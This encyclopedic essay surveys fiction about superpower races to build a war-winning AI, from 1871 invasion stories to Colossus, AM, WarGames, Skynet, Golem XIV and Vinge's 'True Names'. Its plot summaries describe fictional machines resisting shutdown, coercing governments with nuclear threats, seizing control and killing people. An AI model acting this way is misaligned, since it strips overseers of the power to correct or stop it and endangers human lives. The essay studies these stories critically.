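# Fiction about AI cyberwar and superpower races to build a war-winning artificial intelligence

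## What story do these works tell, and where did it begin?

In fiction about an AI arms race, rival states compete to build an artificial intelligence that will win their conflict outright. The first full examples date from the 1960s, when the rivals were the United States and the Soviet Union and the machine commanded nuclear missiles. In recent works, the United States' rival is usually China, and the machine fights through computer networks. Most authors are novelists and film-makers, but in the 2020s some AI researchers have also written forecasting scenarios with specific dates, which they offer as possible futures.

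The settings change more than the plot does. In its complete form the plot has five steps:

1. Two powers distrust each other.
2. Each builds a machine in secret, and hurries because it assumes the other is further along.
3. One machine awakens, meaning that it becomes self-aware or starts to act on aims of its own. In more technical versions it crosses a threshold of ability instead.
4. That machine defeats the rival's defences within hours.
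5. The winner rules the world, or the machine does.

Few works contain all five. Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) comes close. In it, the superpowers race to build a military AI, and the machine AM gains control of the nuclear weapons and kills everyone except a handful of people it keeps to torture. *The Terminator* (1984) has the awakening and the nuclear war, with the superpower rivalry only as background. David Benson, who teaches strategy at a US Air Force school, discusses both in The Strategy Bridge's *AI in Fiction and the Future of War*. He complains that Ellison gives AM powers beyond those of any reasonable AI and never explains them. He adds that such fiction rarely shows anybody developing the machine, so a program seems to go from lines of code to sentience in moments. Both complaints concern steps three and four, which have to work if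 one machine is to win a war.

A *superintelligence* is an artificial system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. *Cyberwar* is conflict in which states break into, disable or take over each other's computer systems. In an *AI arms race*, each state speeds up its AI work because it fears the other will gain a military advantage first. Two countries that both spend heavily on AI for commercial reasons are competing, but they are not yet in an arms race, because they are not acting out of this fear.

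In a *security dilemma*, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. This can start even if neither side wants a war, and it is what happens in the first two steps of the plot. The fifth step always produces a *singleton*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, whether a state, a group or a machine. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world a *decisive strategic advantage*. In these works, that lead comes from *single-machine victory*, a plot device in which possession of one working machine, sometimes one processor, decides the whole conflict.

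### The invention that ends war

These works tell a story older than the computer, in which somebody acquires a weapon that can decide a war by itself. Engravers were selling pictures of such weapons by 1798. The historian I. F. Clarke (1997), in *Before and After The Battle of Dorking*, describes French and British prints of the giant rafts on which Napoleon's soldiers supposedly meant to cross the Channel. One English caption describes a raft 2,100 feet long, propelled by windmills, with 500 cannon and room for 60,000 men. No such raft existed. The rumour began in France, and London printmakers copied the pictures, which sold well in both countries.

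Clarke dates the modern future-war story to May 1871, when *Blackwood's Magazine* published "The Battle of Dorking" anonymously. Its author, George Chesney, was an army engineer who had served in India and had published only an article and a few reviews. He wanted army reform, and in February, just after Germany had beaten France with startling speed, he suggested to his publisher that a story about a successful invasion of England might show readers the need for it. In the story, an old man tells his grandchildren about the invasion fifty years earlier. The enemy lands on the south coast and routs the half-trained volunteers, including the narrator, and the empire breaks up.

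In Chesney's *The Battle of Dorking* (1871), many of the navy's ships are scattered overseas, and the enemy's secret weapons, the "fatal engines", destroy the rest within minutes. Clarke attributes the navy's failure to the fleet's distance, while *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* attributes it to the engines. A secret weapon that decides a campaign almost at once therefore already appears in 1871, but it belongs to the enemy, and Chesney, whose subject is conscription, spends little time on it.

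The pamphlet edition sold more than 80,000 copies in a few months, by Clarke's count from the publisher's letters. Gladstone, the prime minister, spoke out against its alarmism, and about twenty replies appeared. *The Times* commissioned one of them, "The Second Armada", to give a different account of what followed the fictional last stand at Dorking. By 1914 writers had produced more than 400 invasion novels and stories, several of them by officers who hoped to win public support for a tactic they favoured.

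Clarke makes two observations about Chesney's method that also apply to AI stories. The first is that the warning works only if readers can trace the defeat to present policy. The second is that Chesney chose Germany as the invader because, with France beaten, no other power could conceivably have attempted an invasion. He had no quarrel with Germany, which was on good terms with Britain at the time. Writers of this type of warning story choose a villain for its capability and can add the hostility afterwards, and a government in a security dilemma reasons in much the same way.

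A more hopeful kind of story ran alongside these "rearm-or-die" stories, as Chris Hables Gray calls them in *There Will Be War!* (1994). Nineteenth-century writers, inventors and scientists argued that new weapons would make war obsolete, and Gray lists the routes they proposed: world government, general disarmament, or a peace imposed by America. An early French example is *La guerre finale* (1885), published under the name Barillet-Lagargousse. In the English publisher's description, reproduced in The Riddle of the Sands' *Works*, an online catalogue of future-war fiction, Europe's arms race ends in deadlock because the weapons have become too powerful to beat, and only an ultimate war can bring peace.

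H. G. Wells (1914) worked out the hopeful version in physical detail in *The World Set Free*, a novel he wrote in 1913 about a war in 1956. Its atomic bomb is a black sphere two feet across, which an airman arms by biting a celluloid stud to let air in. The bomb then keeps exploding, because its fictional element, Carolinum, gives out half its remaining energy every seventeen days. It melts into the ground and turns into a small volcano that nobody can approach or put out. Wells took the science from the chemist Frederick Soddy's book on radium, and Scientific American's reviewer wrote in May 1914 that the bomb was described so definitely that one could almost believe it existed.

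In Wells's story, the bomb decides nothing because both sides have it on the same night. An air raid destroys the allied War Control in Paris and kills the marshal whom his staff regard as the brain of the western world. A young French airman hears the news, laughs, spends five minutes on the telephone and leaves for Berlin before dawn with one companion and three bombs. He remarks that "strategy and reasons of state" are over. The narrator introduces the bomb, with some irony, as the ultimate explosive that was to give the "decisive touch" to war.

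Wells's novel still ends in peace. According to the University of Illinois Library's *H. G. Wells. The World Set Free*, the nations disband in favour of a utopian world government so as not to risk further use of the bomb. This government is a singleton, formed by consent after everyone has lost. In a 1921 preface, Wells admitted the weak point in this ending. He had supposed "a sort of epidemic of sanity" among rulers, but after the real war he saw a feeble League of Nations instead. He still held to his main thesis, that separate sovereign states could not survive the progress of science.

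### Franklin and the American superweapon

American writers more often expected the weapon to work. In *War Stars*, the literary scholar H. Bruce Franklin (1988) traced that expectation from the steamboat inventor Robert Fulton to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s missile shield that critics nicknamed Star Wars. Fulton built submarines and naval mines around 1800. In remarks reprinted in CounterPunch's *In Memoriam* (2024), Franklin described Fulton's invention as an attempt at the ultimate defensive weapon, one that would end wars.

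Franklin argues that Americans kept pursuing a weapon of this sort, each time expecting it to end all war and make American ideals triumph everywhere, and that the pursuit led instead to terror and endless war. One of his examples is *Edison's Conquest of Mars*, an American sequel to Wells's *The War of the Worlds* that appeared shortly after it. In the sequel, Thomas Edison invents a disintegrator beam, exterminates the Martians and unifies the Earth behind America. The real Edison expressed similar ideas. Gray, drawing on Franklin's book, quotes his 1915 prediction of wars in which machines would do the fighting and the soldier would be a machinist, and his advice in 1922 that nations go on experimenting with weapons until war became "unthinkable, and therefore impossible".

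Franklin's inventors tended to overlook a problem with calling a weapon "defensive". If a weapon makes one country safe from all the others, the others have no defence against that country, so they have good reason to build their own or to strike before the first weapon is ready.

Franklin claims that stories contributed a good deal to the making of these weapons. In a passage that Gray quotes from his introduction, he reasons that some people had to imagine the weapons before anyone could make them, and that many more had to imagine a desirable future with the weapons in it before anyone would pay for them. The blurb printed by the bookseller ValoreBooks goes further and credits obscure fiction from before the First World War with influencing President Truman's decision to drop the atomic bomb. The Kirkus reviewer was less persuaded when the book came out, and thought that Franklin's critiques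 of countless science-fiction works occasionally stretched the point and that the record of real enthusiasts, from Fulton to the bomber generals, would have been enough.

That objection seems right, within limits. Two centuries of repetition are good evidence that Americans expected a war-ending weapon, but much weaker evidence that novels caused anyone to build one. Gray himself accepts that science fiction alone does not produce weapons. The best-documented link in this material is the physicist Leo Szilard, who had read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* by 1932. He went on to work out how a nuclear chain reaction could run, and later wrote that after the splitting of uranium Wells's predictions "appeared suddenly real to me". But Szilard was Hungarian and the novel was English, so his example fits poorly with a thesis about the American imagination.

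### The computer takes over the role

By the early 1950s the electronic computer had become another candidate for the decisive weapon. In Bernard Wolfe's novel *Limbo* (1952), the third world war involves a war computer called EMSIAC. Arthur C. Clarke's comic story "The Pacifist" (1956) is about a military-analysis computer named Karl, after the strategist Carl von Clausewitz. Karl disobeys only because its programmer rigged it to solve harmless mathematics but answer the general's military questions with insults.

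*Gog* (1954), an American film directed by Herbert L. Strock, is closer to cyberwar than anything else of its period. A secret base under the New Mexico desert is building a space station, and a single computer, NOVAC, controls all of the base's equipment. Scientists start to die in what look like malfunctions. The investigator finds that somebody hid a radio receiver and transmitter inside NOVAC while it was being built in Switzerland, without its designer's knowledge. An enemy plane circles overhead and beams in commands, undetected by radar because its body is fibreglass. Through NOVAC the enemy also controls two robots, Gog and Magog, and sends them to the base's reactor to set off a nuclear explosion. The investigator fights them with a flame-thrower, and Gog finally stops when two American jet fighters shoot down the plane.

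The story contains much of a modern network attack: hardware tampered with in a foreign factory, remote control through a hidden channel, and a base left defenceless because one machine runs everything in it. NOVAC never becomes self-aware. It follows orders regardless of who sends them, and the danger ends when the signal stops. The officials draw a very Franklin-like moral and launch a small space station with telescopes to watch for further sabotage. The Secretary of Defense remarks with satisfaction that nothing will take them by surprise again.

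Philip K. Dick's novel *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) begins where a race for supremacy would end, with the world already under one ruler. According to the novel's page on the fan site The World Dick Made, the nations agree, after an atomic war that ends in 1992, to give absolute power to supercomputers, which they take to be objective and impartial. The new order, Unity, resembles Wells's world government with a computer in charge. It has eleven regional divisions, and only its managing director may communicate with the ruling machine, Vulcan 3. Vulcan 3 and an older machine, Vulcan 2, plot to destroy each other, with humanity caught between them. The site dismisses the novel as a by-the-numbers potboiler. If a routine paperback could use a scheming supercomputer as its villain in 1960, readers presumably found the idea easy to accept.

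The machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) is the least intelligent of the group, but its rationale is the most carefully worked out. A deranged American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador reveals that his country has a doomsday device, a store of buried bombs that will make the Earth's surface uninhabitable. Computers will set it off if a nuclear weapon lands on Soviet soil or if anyone tries to disarm it. The Soviets built it partly because it was cheaper than keeping up with the arms race, and partly because they had read in the *New York Times* that the Americans were working on one and feared a "doomsday gap". They have not yet announced it, and Strangelove, the president's adviser, points out that the device cannot deter anyone who doesn't know about it.

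Kubrick's source for this was *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) by Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Kahn discussed a doomsday machine as a thought experiment. He listed the qualities a government should want in a deterrent, such as being frightening, certain to act and cheap, and found that the machine had most of them. He rejected it because no one could control it. Once a government installs such a device, it can no longer change its mind, which is what the president in the film most needs to do.

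Kahn's doomsday machine, however, is uncontrollable only in a limited sense. It cannot be recalled, just as Wells's bomb cannot be put out, but neither has aims of its own, and an engineer with the plans could predict what each would do. NOVAC obeys whoever holds the transmitter. Vulcan 3 is different in kind, because it forms purposes that nobody gave it and acts on them against its rival. The AI version of the superweapon story adds a weapon that has its own aims and may disobey. In the older stories, the great danger for a state was finishing the race second. Once the machine can refuse an order, the state that finishes first can lose too, as the Americans do in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), when their missile computer comes to terms with its Soviet counterpart.

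## How did Cold War writers imagine a race between military computers?

The Americans in *Colossus* don't know they are in a race. Their country, which Jones calls the United States of North America, has spent about ten years secretly building a computer to command its nuclear missiles. They learn that the Soviet Union has built one too, called Guardian, only after they switch theirs on. By a strict definition this is hardly an AI arms race, since two governments in the same position have had the same idea, and the Americans never speed up out of fear of a Soviet machine.

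Jones was a British writer who reportedly served as a Royal Navy commander in the Second World War. *Colossus* was his first novel and the first of a trilogy. It is also the best of the three, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Jones, D F*. Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) follows the novel closely, with a few differences that affect who wins.

### Why the President wants a machine

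The novel's opening chapter, which BingeBooks reproduces, is mostly a conversation in the White House. Charles Forbin, the chief designer of Colossus, reports that the computer is ready. The President wants it partly because he expects it to take over the responsibility for millions of lives that presidents have carried since Roosevelt. He recalls the sign on Truman's desk, "The buck stops here". He also thinks Colossus will "fix the cold war", so he plans to declassify the whole project at once and show diagrams and photographs on international television with a Soviet reporter in the room. This would avoid the mistake of the Soviets in *Dr. Strangelove*, whose deterrent fails because they announce it too late.

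The public case for Colossus rests on its lack of feeling. SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones* quotes a passage from the novel: "It shows no fear, no hate, no envy". The machine also cannot act unless there is a threat. A country defended by Colossus could spend less on its army and more on its people. The President announces to the world that the defence of the free world is now "the responsibility of a machine", in a passage Kirkus Reviews quoted in 1967.

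Nobody can turn Colossus off. In the film it lies under the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat. The SFFWorld reviewer found Jones's explanation, that safeguards would make Colossus vulnerable, plausible but not great. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a long analysis of the film, accepts nearly everything else in the plot but objects to the missing off switch. The objection is right as engineering, but the omission makes more sense as nuclear strategy, because a spy or a mutinous general might also reach a switch meant for the President, and an enemy who knows of it may gamble on it. Kahn saw the same exchange of control for certainty in his doomsday machine and rejected it, while Jones's Americans accept it.

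Forbin has doubts, but they are late and vague. He compares the project to "the old race to the moon", when everyone hurried to get there first and nobody considered what it was for. He also recalls an insecticide that killed the natural enemies of the red mite and left whole townships to the mites. The President answers that they beat the mites in the end. Forbin replies that they could withdraw the insecticide, but this time "there is no way of walking back". He mentions almost in passing that Colossus spent three days and nights carrying out its own final inspection, because research groups at Yale and Boston had concluded that it would do the job better than they could. Its builders are therefore relying on the machine's own report that it is sound before anyone has activated it. The President is delighted and orders activation within about two days.

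### Colossus meets Guardian

Colossus's first act is to warn its operators that another system exists and give its coordinates. In the film, the director of the CIA admits that his agency had seen signs of a large Soviet defence project without knowing what it was. The scientists stay calm, and HiLobrow's *KLAATU YOU (41)* (2020) highlights their remark that the history of science is full of simultaneous discoveries. In the novel, Moscow may have learned about Colossus from Jack Fisher, a senior mathematician on the American project and a Soviet spy, in which case only the Soviets were racing.

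Colossus then asks to communicate with Guardian. This request is the closest the story comes to an awakening, because Forbin designed the machine only to react. Both governments agree, and the American president hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do. The two computers begin with multiplication tables and reach calculus in less than an hour. Within hours, Forbin tells the President that the printout contains a new statement about gravitation and that science seems to be advancing hundreds of years in seconds. Soon the machines are using a language nobody else can follow. Sci-fi Interfaces points out that the audience has only Forbin's word for most of this, because the film never really shows the intelligence at work. Still, Jones gives the machine some stages to pass through, which is more than Benson found in Ellison.

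The two leaders fear that the machines are trading military secrets, so they agree to cut the line. Colossus and Guardian demand that the leaders restore it. When they refuse, each machine launches a missile at the other's country.

The threat works because each computer controls its country's defences as well as its missiles. Colossus can let Guardian's missile hit America, and Guardian can let Colossus's missile hit the Soviet Union. In the novel the leaders submit and the computers destroy both missiles, though the explosions still kill thousands. In the film Colossus stops the missile heading for Texas. The Soviets try to restore the connection, as Sci-fi Interfaces notes, but they are too slow, and the American missile destroys a Siberian oil complex and a nearby town. Both governments lie about it afterwards, with the Americans describing a failed test flight and the Soviets blaming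 a meteorite.

The superpowers now cooperate, which they had not done when they feared only each other. Forbin meets his Soviet counterpart, Kuprin, to plan against the machines. The machines find out, judge Kuprin redundant and threaten Moscow to make Soviet agents kill him. Forbin concludes that Colossus's power lies entirely in its warheads, which people still have to maintain. The two governments start replacing the detonators with fakes, a job they expect to take three years. Colossus can launch missiles but cannot aim them, so it orders both countries to redirect their arsenals at states not yet under its control. The conspirators are overjoyed, because the work gives them an excuse to reach the missiles sooner. But Colossus has been watching them throughout, and it detonates two missiles, one in each country, killing thousands more. In the novel it also destroys Los Angeles with a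 Soviet missile.

After the merger, the single machine calls itself Unity and addresses the public as World Control. TCM's *The Forbin Project* prints much of its speech, which offers people a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and "the peace of unburied death". It promises to solve famine, overpopulation and disease, and says humans will lose only the emotion of pride. When it predicts that Forbin will come to love it, he answers "Never!" in the film, while the novel ends with a slightly less firm "Never?"

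Critics disagree about whether the American computer destroys Guardian, its Soviet counterpart, or merges with it. The merger is the better reading, because the film's machine announces a fusion and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* also describes two computers ruling as a single entity. USC's *Colossus*, an academic essay on the film, instead describes the American computer destroying the Soviet one and taking both arsenals, which would mean that an American machine had won the race, but not on America's behalf. The merger also suits the USC essay's most interesting suggestion, that the computers are a post-war generation rebelling against their parents and settling the Cold War on their own terms.

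### A machine that does what it was built for

Colossus never abandons its assignment. "The object in constructing me was to prevent war", it says in a line that RetroZap's *Colossus* quotes, adding that it has attained this object. Its builders wanted to prevent war by keeping America safe from the Soviet Union, but the machine finds it more reliable to rule both countries. Like Kahn's doomsday machine, Colossus can't be recalled, but it can also choose its own means.

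AI researchers call part of this *instrumental convergence*, meaning that a system with almost any goal has reason to seek the same things along the way, such as better hardware, more resources and protection from interference. Jones described this behaviour in 1966, though not the theory behind it. Sci-fi Interfaces identifies several examples in the film. Colossus improves its reasoning and equipment, seizes weapons, and kills people who get in its way. It also orders the construction of a still larger computer, on the Isle of Wight in the novel and on Crete in the film, and evicts the inhabitants.

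The result is less clearly a defeat than the film's tone implies. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction sums up the message as saying that it is better to be "human and idiotic", even at the risk of nuclear war, than to surrender to machines. War does end in the film, and Hackaday, a technology site, considers the film unusual because the computers appear to succeed. A viewer who thinks nuclear war is likely enough in any given year could side with Colossus, and some good lines in the film support that view. No one could have known in 1970 that the superpowers would pull back from nuclear war without a machine dictator, but they did, and Sci-fi Interfaces observes that this weakens the case for Colossus.

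Jones himself became more sympathetic to the machine in two sequels, which Dellinger (2019) summarises in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*. In *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), the computer has ruled for five years, a sect worships it, and Forbin has become its reluctant apostle. Rebels wipe its memory with help from Martians, and learn too late that it had been preparing to defend the Earth against them. In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the rebels have to restart it, and it remains humanity's guardian until people can guard themselves. The sequels dilute the warning, as the Encyclopedia complains. By the end of the trilogy, Colossus is the defence system that the President had promised, except that it protects all of humanity and no one controls it.

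### AM, which hates

Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" appeared in March 1967, a few months after Jones's novel, and its computers also link up. Jones's machines are supposed to prevent a war, but Ellison's help to run one that has already started. The Cold War turns into the Third World War, which grows too complex for people to handle, so China, Russia and America each sink shafts and install a computer called AM. They add to it until the machines honeycomb the planet.

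Ellison describes the awakening in one sentence. In the passage that LitCharts' *Humanity vs Technology* reproduces, AM one day "woke up and knew who he was", linked himself, and fed in the killing data until only five people were left. Readers usually take this to mean that the three national machines became one, and no other reading seems plausible. But Ellison doesn't say whether they merged as equals or whether one absorbed the others. The narrator is also retelling the story more than a century later to calm a fellow prisoner, so even the war may not have happened quite as he tells it.

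Unlike Colossus, whose makers had boasted that it felt no hate, AM feels little else. In a speech quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, AM says that 387.44 million miles of printed circuits are too short to measure its hatred of humans. Ted, the narrator, explains that people gave the machine a mind but no use for it. AM can think but cannot go anywhere or belong anywhere, so it takes revenge on the species that made it.

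By then it no longer matters which country won, and nobody in the story asks. Ted and a fellow prisoner, Ellen, kill the other three to free them from torture, and then he kills her too. AM turns him into a soft, mouthless thing that cannot kill itself, and he concludes that AM "had won, simply". It is an odd victory, because AM is as trapped as before and has one person left to hate, whereas Colossus at least gets the peaceful world it was aiming for.

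AM knows how to kill because three governments spent years supplying it with the data, and it needs no new weapon to finish the killing. As in *Colossus*, the machine's power over people comes mostly from things they had already connected to it. LitCharts concludes that people are responsible for the technology they create, which fits the ending but understates the role of the war.

### WarGames and Skynet

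The best-known American films of the 1980s leave out the rival's computer. In John Badham's *WarGames* (1983), the American machine, WOPR, has no Soviet counterpart. It already runs war simulations, and officials give it control of the launches because too many missile officers failed to turn their keys in an exercise. A teenager looking for unreleased computer games dials into it by accident and chooses to play global thermonuclear war as the Soviet Union. KQED notes that nobody told the defence network the war was only a game.

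WOPR feeds its simulated Soviet attack to the screens at the air-defence headquarters, and the officers there nearly launch real missiles in response. Once they realise their mistake, the computer starts working out the launch codes itself so that it can finish the game. It does this because its program requires it to try to win and it cannot tell a game from a war, not because it has a grievance or wants to rule.

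The teenager and the program's original author get it to play noughts and crosses against itself. Every game between competent players ends in a draw, and the machine learns that some games have no winner. It runs through its nuclear war plans, finds no winner in any of them, and gives up. It remarks that "the only winning move is not to play" and suggests a game of chess instead.

The lesson of *WarGames* is sound within limits. Comparing nuclear war to noughts and crosses makes the war look milder than it is, because a drawn nuclear war kills most of the players. WOPR finds no winning move because each side in its simulations keeps enough missiles to hit back. If one side could destroy the other's arsenal first, the same search might turn up a winning move, and a machine built only to win would presumably play it. The happy ending therefore depends on the military balance of 1983 as much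 as on the computer's capacity to learn. President Reagan saw the film and asked his generals whether someone could break into military computers that way.

Skynet, the American defence computer of *The Terminator* (1984), comes to the opposite conclusion from similar training. Its makers had taught it to look for enemies. A soldier from the future explains that the military connected Skynet to everything and trusted it to run it all. Then it "got smart" and began to regard all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side". That phrase is nearly the film's only reference to the superpowers.

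*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) explains how Skynet gained control of American weapons. The company Cyberdyne develops a revolutionary processor by studying a damaged chip from the first film's killer robot. The military puts Cyberdyne's computers in its bombers, which then fly perfectly without crews, and Congress funds Skynet to take over strategic defence. Skynet becomes self-aware within weeks. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it launches American missiles at Russia. The boy hearing this asks why Skynet would attack Russia, since the Russians are now friends, and he is told that Skynet knows the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

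Skynet uses Colossus's method without a second computer in Moscow, because the Russians will retaliate as they have always promised to, and their missiles will kill its enemies. The two governments are now friends, but the security dilemma persists in the weapons they still point at each other. Three billion people die. Skynet does not win either, at least in the first two films. In the future of the 1984 film, the human resistance has beaten it, and it sends a killer back in time as a last resort. In the sequel, the heroes destroy the chip and the research before Skynet exists. Campaigners against autonomous weapons later used the franchise's robots in their warnings, although in the films a command computer caused the catastrophe and the robots came afterward.

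### Machines with better things to do

Two European works begin with a similar military project but then turn away from the war. In Dino Buzzati's novella *The Singularity* (1960), the Italian Ministry of Defence summons the scientist Ermanno Ismani to a secret site in the mountains. There he and his wife, Elisa, find a machine that fills a valley and far surpasses human intelligence. Its creators believe it is alive. *The 1960s Novella That Got AI (Mostly) Right* (2024), published by the Washington defence think tank CNAS, praises Buzzati for showing builders who struggle to understand the size and consequences of what they have made.

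The chief designer has secretly modelled the machine's personality on his dead wife, Laura, whom he loved and who was unfaithful to him. The ministry paid for a strategic instrument, but he used the money to bring her back. She wants a body, and her misery at not having one makes her dangerous to the people around her. No foreign machine answers her, and no missile is launched. The machine awakens because the designer could not leave his dead wife in peace, and the arms race matters to the story mainly because it funds his work.

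Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* comes closer to the American plot, but its computer refuses to serve the military. Lem published the first part in 1973, in a collection of introductions to imaginary books, and the complete version in 1981. It is written as a future scholarly edition of a computer's lectures, with introductory material that includes a piece by a retired general. The Pentagon has financed a long series of increasingly intelligent computers to take over strategic planning. Golem XIV, the most capable of them, announces that it has no interest in American military doctrine or America's position in the world. Threats to dismantle it have no effect, and a later machine built specially for military work also refuses to cooperate. The army gives Golem up as a loss, and it goes to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to scholars on the shortcomings of human evolution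 and the nature of its own mind until it eventually stops speaking.

Lem and Jones disagree about whether a machine keeps its goal as it becomes more intelligent. Jones's Colossus pursues its original goal with fewer scruples, while Lem's Golem discards its goal as beneath its attention. If Jones is right, the outcome depends on how the builders word the goal. Lem's view implies that a general cannot buy a superintelligence to serve him, because any machine intelligent enough to be worth having would lose interest in military aims. Neither writer offers an argument that would settle the matter. Lem's version is better for the rest of the world, although the Pentagon's money is wasted.

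Isaac Asimov had already made fun of the idea in "The Machine That Won the War" (1961). Humanity has just beaten the alien Denebians, and everybody credits the giant computer Multivac. Three of the men responsible then reveal to one another that the computer had nothing to do with the victory. The chief programmer invented data because the reports he received were unreliable. The man who interpreted the output altered it because he didn't trust the machine. The director didn't trust the interpretation, so he made his decisions by tossing a coin.

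### Who wins?

| Work | Who builds the machine | What the machine does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Singularity* (1960) | Italian defence ministry | Longs for a body | No war |
| "The Machine That Won the War" (1961) | Humanity, against aliens | Produces advice that nobody trusts | Humanity wins without it |
| *Colossus* (1966; film 1970) | United States and Soviet Union, separately | Merges with its rival | The joint machine rules both |
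| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | America, Russia and China | Links up and kills nearly everyone | AM wins, and gains nothing |
| *Golem XIV* (1973, 1981) | United States | Declines to serve | No war |
| *WarGames* (1983) | United States | Finds no winning move and stops | Stalemate, and peace continues |
| *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991) | United States | Turns the two arsenals on everyone | Human survivors beat it, or prevent it |

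No state in these famous computer stories wins by owning the better machine. This is striking because victory for a state is close to the whole point of Franklin's American superweapon tradition. But the pattern is weaker than it looks. Only Jones and Ellison have rival machines that could merge, and Ellison leaves the merger vague. Golem refuses an order on principle, while WOPR works through its assignment and finds that it cannot be done. Buzzati's machine has no opponent, so it is not evidence about how such contests end.

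Rival machines do not always get along. In Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer*, two computers that serve the same world government try to destroy each other. HiLobrow remarks that the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) explored the tension between two superintelligent systems, whereas Jones's machines merely become "cybernetic buddies". Jones gives little reason for their friendship except that neither has any other equal. Colossus was built to defend America against all threats and could as easily have treated Guardian as the most serious one, but Jones made them allies because he wanted both governments to lose.

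The seven entries are also the stories that people still read, watch and argue about. Stories in which the American computer beats the Soviet one and all ends well may have been easier to forget. *Gog* (1954) ended in roughly that way, but with jet fighters in place of the computer. The surviving works all cast doubt on their governments' assumption that a machine built with their money will stay on their side. Colossus, AM and Skynet turn the weapons against the people who supplied them, and Golem, who has no use for weapons, refuses even to discuss strategy.

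## How did the story change when the war moved onto networks and the rival became China?

Colossus sits under a mountain, where its makers cannot reach it. In the early 1980s some writers began to imagine the machine instead as a program that could copy itself from one computer to another. An enemy could not simply bomb it, and could never be sure of having found every copy. John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) had already called such a program a "worm". China became the rival about twenty years later, and even then it was seldom the only one.

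### A program that nobody switched off

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science, made the network the battlefield in his novella "True Names" (1981). Its hackers call themselves warlocks and experience the world's linked computers as a landscape of castles and swamps. Warlocks hide their real names, because anyone who learns one can find the person behind it. The American government learns that Mr. Slippery is Roger Pollack, a novelist in northern California, and forces him to hunt a stranger called the Mailman, who seems to be taking over databases worldwide and claims to have arranged a revolution in Venezuela. The Mailman communicates only in writing and takes hours to reply, so Pollack and his ally Erythrina start to wonder whether he is an invader from space.

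After the war, Erythrina works out the truth about the Mailman. About ten years earlier, a team at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, had tried to automate the protection of government systems. They wrote a small kernel that could live inside larger systems and grow there unattended. Their managers saw the parallel with Frankenstein, or at least a threat to their own power, and cancelled the project, which was also expensive and slow. Somebody left a copy running, and it became the Mailman. Its replies took hours because it needed hours of processing to produce seconds of self-awareness. After several years of growth, it had been awake, in the human sense, for only fifteen or twenty hours.

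In Vinge's story, the awakening takes years, and he accounts for the computing time it needs, whereas Benson complained that programs in this kind of fiction go from code to sentience in moments. The need for computing power also decides the battle. The Mailman's lieutenant, a simulated person called DON.MAC, has hidden copies of himself everywhere, and a new one starts each time the warlocks erase the last. They beat him by taking away the processors he runs on, until the copies have too little computing power left to think. As he loses, he lashes out with whatever he still controls, and missiles explode in their silos across the middle of the United States.

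For a short while Pollack and Erythrina control every connected computer on or near the Earth, and they discuss keeping that control. Erythrina has already run a simulation and found that enough independent military forces remain that they would have to destroy four large cities, perhaps six, and would then need a secret police. They give the power back. Many later writers skip Vinge's point that whoever holds the whole network still has to deal with people who are not on it. In the story, the only way to do that is nuclear blackmail.

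No foreign state is involved. The United States builds the machine and forgets about it, the machine almost takes over the world, and the damage to computer systems causes a global depression. Erythrina turns out to be an old woman in Providence, a former military programmer whose memory is failing. She has adapted the Mailman's kernel to hold her own mind, and moves a little more of herself into it every time she connects. Pollack could still stop her but decides not to, because he trusts her. The story treats this as a happy ending, although everyone's future now depends on her good character.

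### *Softwar* and its author

The superpowers return in *Softwar* (1984), a French thriller by Thierry Breton and Denis Beneich. France sells the Soviet Union a Cray-1, an American supercomputer, for weather forecasting. During an export-control inspection, American agents plant a "soft bomb" in it, a few extra instructions that stop the machine when it processes certain weather data from Saint Thomas, in the US Virgin Islands. Since the island is American, Washington can presumably set the bomb off with an ordinary weather report. The computer fails on the day Soviet officials come to see it, then works again the next morning without being repaired.

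Yulia, a Soviet software engineer who once studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finds the instructions. She then inspects a second imported system and finds a small extra processor and two memory chips added to each of the Soviet-made computers attached to it. If the word VENIK appears at a particular place in the computer's memory, this added hardware erases everything and locks the machine. Her own government installed it so that it can shut down transport, power stations and factories in any distant region that gives it trouble.

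Moscow sends Yulia to Geneva to denounce the American sabotage at a summit. Washington sends her former professor and lover, who now works for its agency, to talk her out of it. Instead, she tells him about the Soviet devices and asks him to give the story to the press so that her government will have to remove them.

No program in *Softwar* is intelligent or becomes so. The book has tampered hardware, as *Gog* (1954) did, but this time on both sides. Its more original idea is that the worst weapon lets a government switch off its own provinces, which makes cyberwar useful even without a foreign enemy. The sabotage also works without anyone knowing that an attack has happened, which would be harder to achieve with a missile.

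Breton was 29 when the novel came out. According to OECD's *Thierry Breton*, a speaker biography, he was then running Forma Systems, a small company he had founded in the United States in 1981, and *Softwar* sold two million copies in about a dozen languages. The sales figure probably comes from Breton or his staff. According to his European Commission (2022) CV, he was later director-general of the computer maker Bull, chief executive of Thomson Multimedia and then of France Télécom, finance minister from 2005 to 2007, chief executive of the technology company Atos from 2008 to 2019, and then European commissioner for the internal market. A hostile column in UnHerd points out that Atos's products included critical software for France's nuclear deterrent.

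As commissioner, Breton helped steer the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. TIME's *Thierry Breton* (2024) describes him as a computer scientist turned science-fiction writer whose 1980s novels anticipated fake news and generative AI. It quotes him as saying, with a laugh, that *Vatican III* (1985) had been "pretty accurate". He called himself an "honest broker" in the final negotiations, which took 38 hours.

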